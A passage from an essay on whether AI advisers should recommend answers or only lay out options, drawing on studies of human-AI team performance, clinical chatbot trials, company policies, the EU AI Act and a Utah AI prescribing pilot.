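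Many people have no such ratio in mind. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel criticise the idea that the doctor supplies the facts and the patient supplies the values, because it assumes that patients' values are already fixed and known to them. They prefer a doctor who discusses with patients what is worth wanting, and who may try to persuade but not coerce them. Their argument is harder to apply to a machine, which has no professional standing to lose, but it suggests that only laying out the options can leave people without help on the hardest part, deciding what to value.

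### Harm, burden and blame

Withholding a good answer can be dangerous. If an assistant has strong reason to suspect an ectopic pregnancy in the 28-year-old woman with abdominal pain, it shouldn't list that alongside a kidney stone and a bowel infection as if all three were equally urgent. She wants to live, so she has no conflict of values to resolve. The break-even arithmetic for lists also showed that withholding an answer does more harm when the AI is more accurate. Withholding is hardest to defend when the AI is reliable, nearly everyone would want the same outcome and there is little time.

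Withholding a recommendation also burdens some people more than others. Benk and Miller's participants needed more time with evidence than with a plain recommendation, and opposing arguments about an X-ray helped mainly the experienced doctors. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. If framing mode works the same way, it will give the most help to people who need it least. But people with little time or skill will also find it hard to notice a wrong recommendation, so giving them one can harm them too.

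Framing mode can also help a company avoid blame. Suppose a man chooses surgery after reading a list that stressed the risk of his cancer spreading but left out the risk of losing erections. Formally, he has made an informed choice, and if he regrets it, the company can say that its assistant recommended nothing. A wrong recommendation would at least be on record as somebody's mistake. Companies may therefore like framing mode for reasons that have little to do with their users' freedom. A log of the layouts would help here too, because an investigator could check it for omissions.

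### What the human's final say costs

The downside of leaving decisions to people has been easier to measure than the benefit. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. They compared performance using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

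| Human and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in deciding tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creating tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, where the human was stronger | +0.46 |

AI helped people, but on average a person working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. People chose from a fixed set of options in deciding tasks and produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, in creating tasks. The gain for creating tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

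In one set of experiments, letting people decide with an AI's help was less accurate than using the AI alone on one task and more accurate on another. People judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

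These figures are evidence against human control of the final decision more than against framing mode. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, and in most of the decision tasks that input was a complete answer, so the losses happened mainly in recommendation mode. Framing mode also leaves the decision to the person, and it gives them less information, so it has no obvious way of avoiding the same loss. The comparison is rather strict, though, because the benchmark is whichever of the person or the AI scored higher in the experiment. When the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck, which a clinic choosing between them in advance couldn't count on.

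Vaccaro and colleagues think the pairs might have done better if the AI had handled only the parts of the task at which it was clearly better. That would favor framing mode, which divides the work this way by having the assistant find the options and the person weigh them. But only three of the experiments split a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to mean much.

Two years later, in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. They had AI agents find and read the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.35 means that a randomly chosen score from people with AI would beat a randomly chosen score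 from the better one alone about 40% of the time. The margins of error for 2024 and 2026 overlap, so the gap hasn't clearly widened.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone, and the researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage. They included only peer-reviewed work, which excludes many tests of the newest models. Experiments that divided the work between person and machine had better results in this larger collection, both against people alone and against the better of the two. That is encouraging, but those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

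### Doctors with a chatbot

The best-known trial of this kind is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had written, scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual sources.

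This result is especially relevant because the marking scheme gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, and sensible next steps, as well as for the final diagnosis. GPT-4 therefore outscored doctors on a task close to laying out a choice, yet doctors who had access to it mostly failed to benefit. Those doctors had no training in how to question it, and they had a chatbot to consult rather than a finished layout on the page.

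The same group got a better result with treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks* (2025), 92 doctors worked through cases about what to do next for a patient. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so doctors using a model can match it on this sort of question, but the trial doesn't show that they can do better than it.

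### Judging first, and asking for the answer

A designer who worries about both withholding the AI's answer and over-reliance on it can let people record their own answer before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this order with 70 clinicians and a customised chatbot. Some clinicians gave their diagnosis first, and others saw the AI's first. Either way, the chatbot then set out where the two opinions agreed and differed. Clinicians who judged first scored 82%, those who saw the AI first scored 85%, and clinicians with ordinary reference sources scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the two orders could be chance, so judging first may not have reduced accuracy, but it brought no visible gain either.

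Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75% of cases correctly, an AI diagnoses 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 cases, there will be on average 7.5 that only she gets right and 22.5 that only the AI gets right. If she stands by her answer in half of the first group, that adds 3.75 correct diagnoses compared with always accepting the AI's. To stay ahead, she must stand by her answer in fewer than one in six of the second group. The two groups look alike to her, because in both she reached a diagnosis and the AI disagreed.

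Mastrianni and colleagues noted that people who have committed to an answer tend to accept less advice, whether right or wrong. Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer therefore reduces over-reliance partly by increasing under-reliance. It seems most worthwhile when the person knows something the AI doesn't.

An assistant can also lay out the choice first and recommend an option only if the person asks. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes that the assistant should be "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker", but should give a recommendation if the user asks for one and has supplied enough context.

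In one of the worked examples, an executive at an AI company is about to divide computing power among four teams. The assistant points out how much depends on the decision and asks whether a meeting full of lobbying is the right way to make it. When the executive replies that there is no time for a longer process, the assistant says it would lean towards a meaningful increase for the alignment team, and discloses that this opinion rests partly on its view of what would benefit society. In another example, the head of an AI company is wondering whether to pause development. The assistant says it can't tell what the right answer is, questions whether the choice is simply between pausing and not pausing, and suggests options such as a 90-day pause with set criteria.

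Forethought found that current assistants usually began detailed analysis without questioning how the user had framed the decision. Its note is based on a couple of days' work, and nobody has tested whether people decide better with such an assistant.

Still, giving a recommendation on request fits the argument from values better than withholding it. If people are entitled to weigh the options themselves, they are also entitled to delegate some of that weighing. An assistant that answers a man who has read about the three treatments and says "just tell me what you would do" isn't taking his decision from him. The weakness is that people in a hurry may ask at once, which turns framing mode into recommendation mode with one extra step. An assistant could reduce this by first asking which way the person is leaning, unless the matter is urgent.

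### Answering some questions and not others

An assistant could also give an answer when it is confident and only lay out the choice when it isn't. Suppose an AI is confident in 70% of cases and right in 95% of those, but right in only 60% of the rest. Someone who always accepted its answer would be right in 84.5% of cases. If people given only a layout would get 70% of the other cases right, then giving answers only in the confident cases would raise the total to 87.5%. The lists that shrank to one item when the model was confident worked similarly. This approach depends on the AI correctly identifying which cases are unclear.

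Wolczynski and colleagues' trial of selective financial advice shows how differently people may react to such a system. In each scenario, the 455 participants made a choice among four or five options, such as which debt to pay off, and then saw either the AI's advice or the message "No advice available". The main measure was how often they switched to the AI's choice in the last two scenarios, where everyone got advice.

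| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as knowledgeable | 38% switched | 53% switched |
| Everyone else | 73% switched | 68% switched |

The fall in the second row could be due to chance. How people responded to the silences depended on how much they thought they knew. Their actual accuracy before seeing advice made no detectable difference, so a designer can't simply give the silent version to people who are good at the task.

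The self-rated experts also found the selective AI less tiring. They rated the mental effort of dealing with its advice at 2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6 for those who got advice every time. Other people's ratings did not change. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that this relief explains the greater acceptance, but they estimate that it accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point rise, which leaves most of the rise unexplained.

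The study's design may have given people some reason to discount the constant AI's advice. Every scenario had two good options, and where the selective AI stayed silent, the constant AI recommended one of them, even to people who had already chosen the other. Some of its advice was therefore pointless, which could have put people off. The researchers checked whether people who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, and found no sign of it.

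When the AI was sometimes silent, self-rated experts' final answers improved relative to everyone else's. But the advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. If the AI made mistakes, the same rise in acceptance would also lead people to accept more of its mistakes.

### Which advisers people choose

It is possible that people don't want a silent adviser at all. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the United States and Britain which of three AI advisers they would consult about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. A questionnaire had first measured each person's values. For someone who put family above achievement, the three advisers would say something like this:

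| Adviser | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares reasons only | Take the promotion | The money will help you care for them | 40% |
| Shares both | Keep the family time | Being present is how you care for them | 31% |
| Shares decision only | Keep the family time | Refusing now leaves you free for a bigger offer | 29% |

People most liked the adviser that used their own values to argue for the option those values seemed to count against. Many people apparently want to hear the best case for the other side in terms they care about. Miller similarly complains that ordinary recommendations leave out the best case for the alternative. The preference also suggests that a decomposition should give, for each option, the strongest reason that the particular person would recognise as a reason.

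The participants never said which option they would choose themselves. Park and colleagues inferred it from the questionnaire, and a person who values family may still want the promotion. All three advisers gave a recommendation, so nobody could pick an adviser that only laid out the choice.

The participants then considered new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job applicants, and this time they could refuse all three advisers. They did so in 12% of choices when the adviser would be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for review, and 38% when it would act alone. The 12% and 38% can be compared fairly because consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, while drafting involved different ones. Participants with the most lopsided values refused drafts in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for those with the most evenly balanced values.

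The choices were hypothetical, and the people making them hadn't seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks. Even so, the pattern fits the weaker version of the premise, in which people welcome an opinion but want to make the decision themselves. It gives little support to the stronger version, in which the assistant should have no opinion to offer.

### Where companies draw the line

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) set out a policy of "guiding—not deciding" when users face personal challenges. Under this policy, if a user asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", "ChatGPT shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and weigh pros and cons. OpenAI said it was introducing this behaviour, which is framing mode, for high-stakes personal decisions.

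The example suits the policy well because ChatGPT gets only one side of the story, and only the user knows how much the boyfriend's faults matter. But if the user had just described being beaten, a list of pros and cons would be the wrong reply, for the same reason that it would be wrong for a suspected ectopic pregnancy.

OpenAI's later guidance is more general. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

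The new text warns that a model following instructions only literally wastes its abilities where people need them most, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. It can therefore state an opinion, but not act on a guess about someone's values.

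Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes these passages and complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they give little guidance for difficult cases. One such case is deciding where helping someone reflect becomes steering them. OpenAI concedes that its current models don't yet fully follow the new text, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026).

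### Where the law draws it

A 2016 American law exempts some clinical decision support software from the medical device rules, including software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a health professional. The exemption protects her judgement by requiring that she can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on it. In 2026, the Food and Drug Administration decided to tolerate some software that shows a single option, moving a little further from the idea that a list is inherently safer.

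That protection is limited by the reader's ability to use the reasons. The exclusion covers only recommendations to professionals, so software that advised the 62-year-old man directly would not qualify, however fully it explained its recommendations.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to rewarding framing mode. It imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to public benefits. Article 6 exempts a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify by performing only a preparatory task for an assessment that someone else makes. The preamble's examples include indexing, searching and translating documents.

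A system that sets out the case for and against each applicant for a benefit, and leaves the decision to an official, is hard to defend as merely preparatory, because researchers found that fault trees and search summaries can steer the people who use them. The exemption for preparatory systems also never applies to systems that profile individuals, so it would not cover many systems that lay out choices about people. An index of documents can steer an official too, by making a page hard to find, but much less directly than a summary of an applicant's weaknesses.

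In a Utah pilot that began in October 2026, by contrast, an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. People have restricted the AI to a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, whereas in the experiments with strict lists, the machine restricted the person's options.

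Acne is a sensible place to try having an assistant recommend a treatment. Most patients want the same thing, and a poor choice of cream usually does limited and reversible harm, so there is little reason to withhold a recommendation on the grounds that the choice depends on the patient's values. That reason is stronger for prostate surgery, where patients want different things and a poor choice can do serious, lasting harm.

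The pilot also collects evidence before relaxing control. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. If the doctors find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of cases means the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients with no serious error, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. These figures assume that the doctors catch every serious error, but they may miss some because they see the AI's prescription before they start checking.
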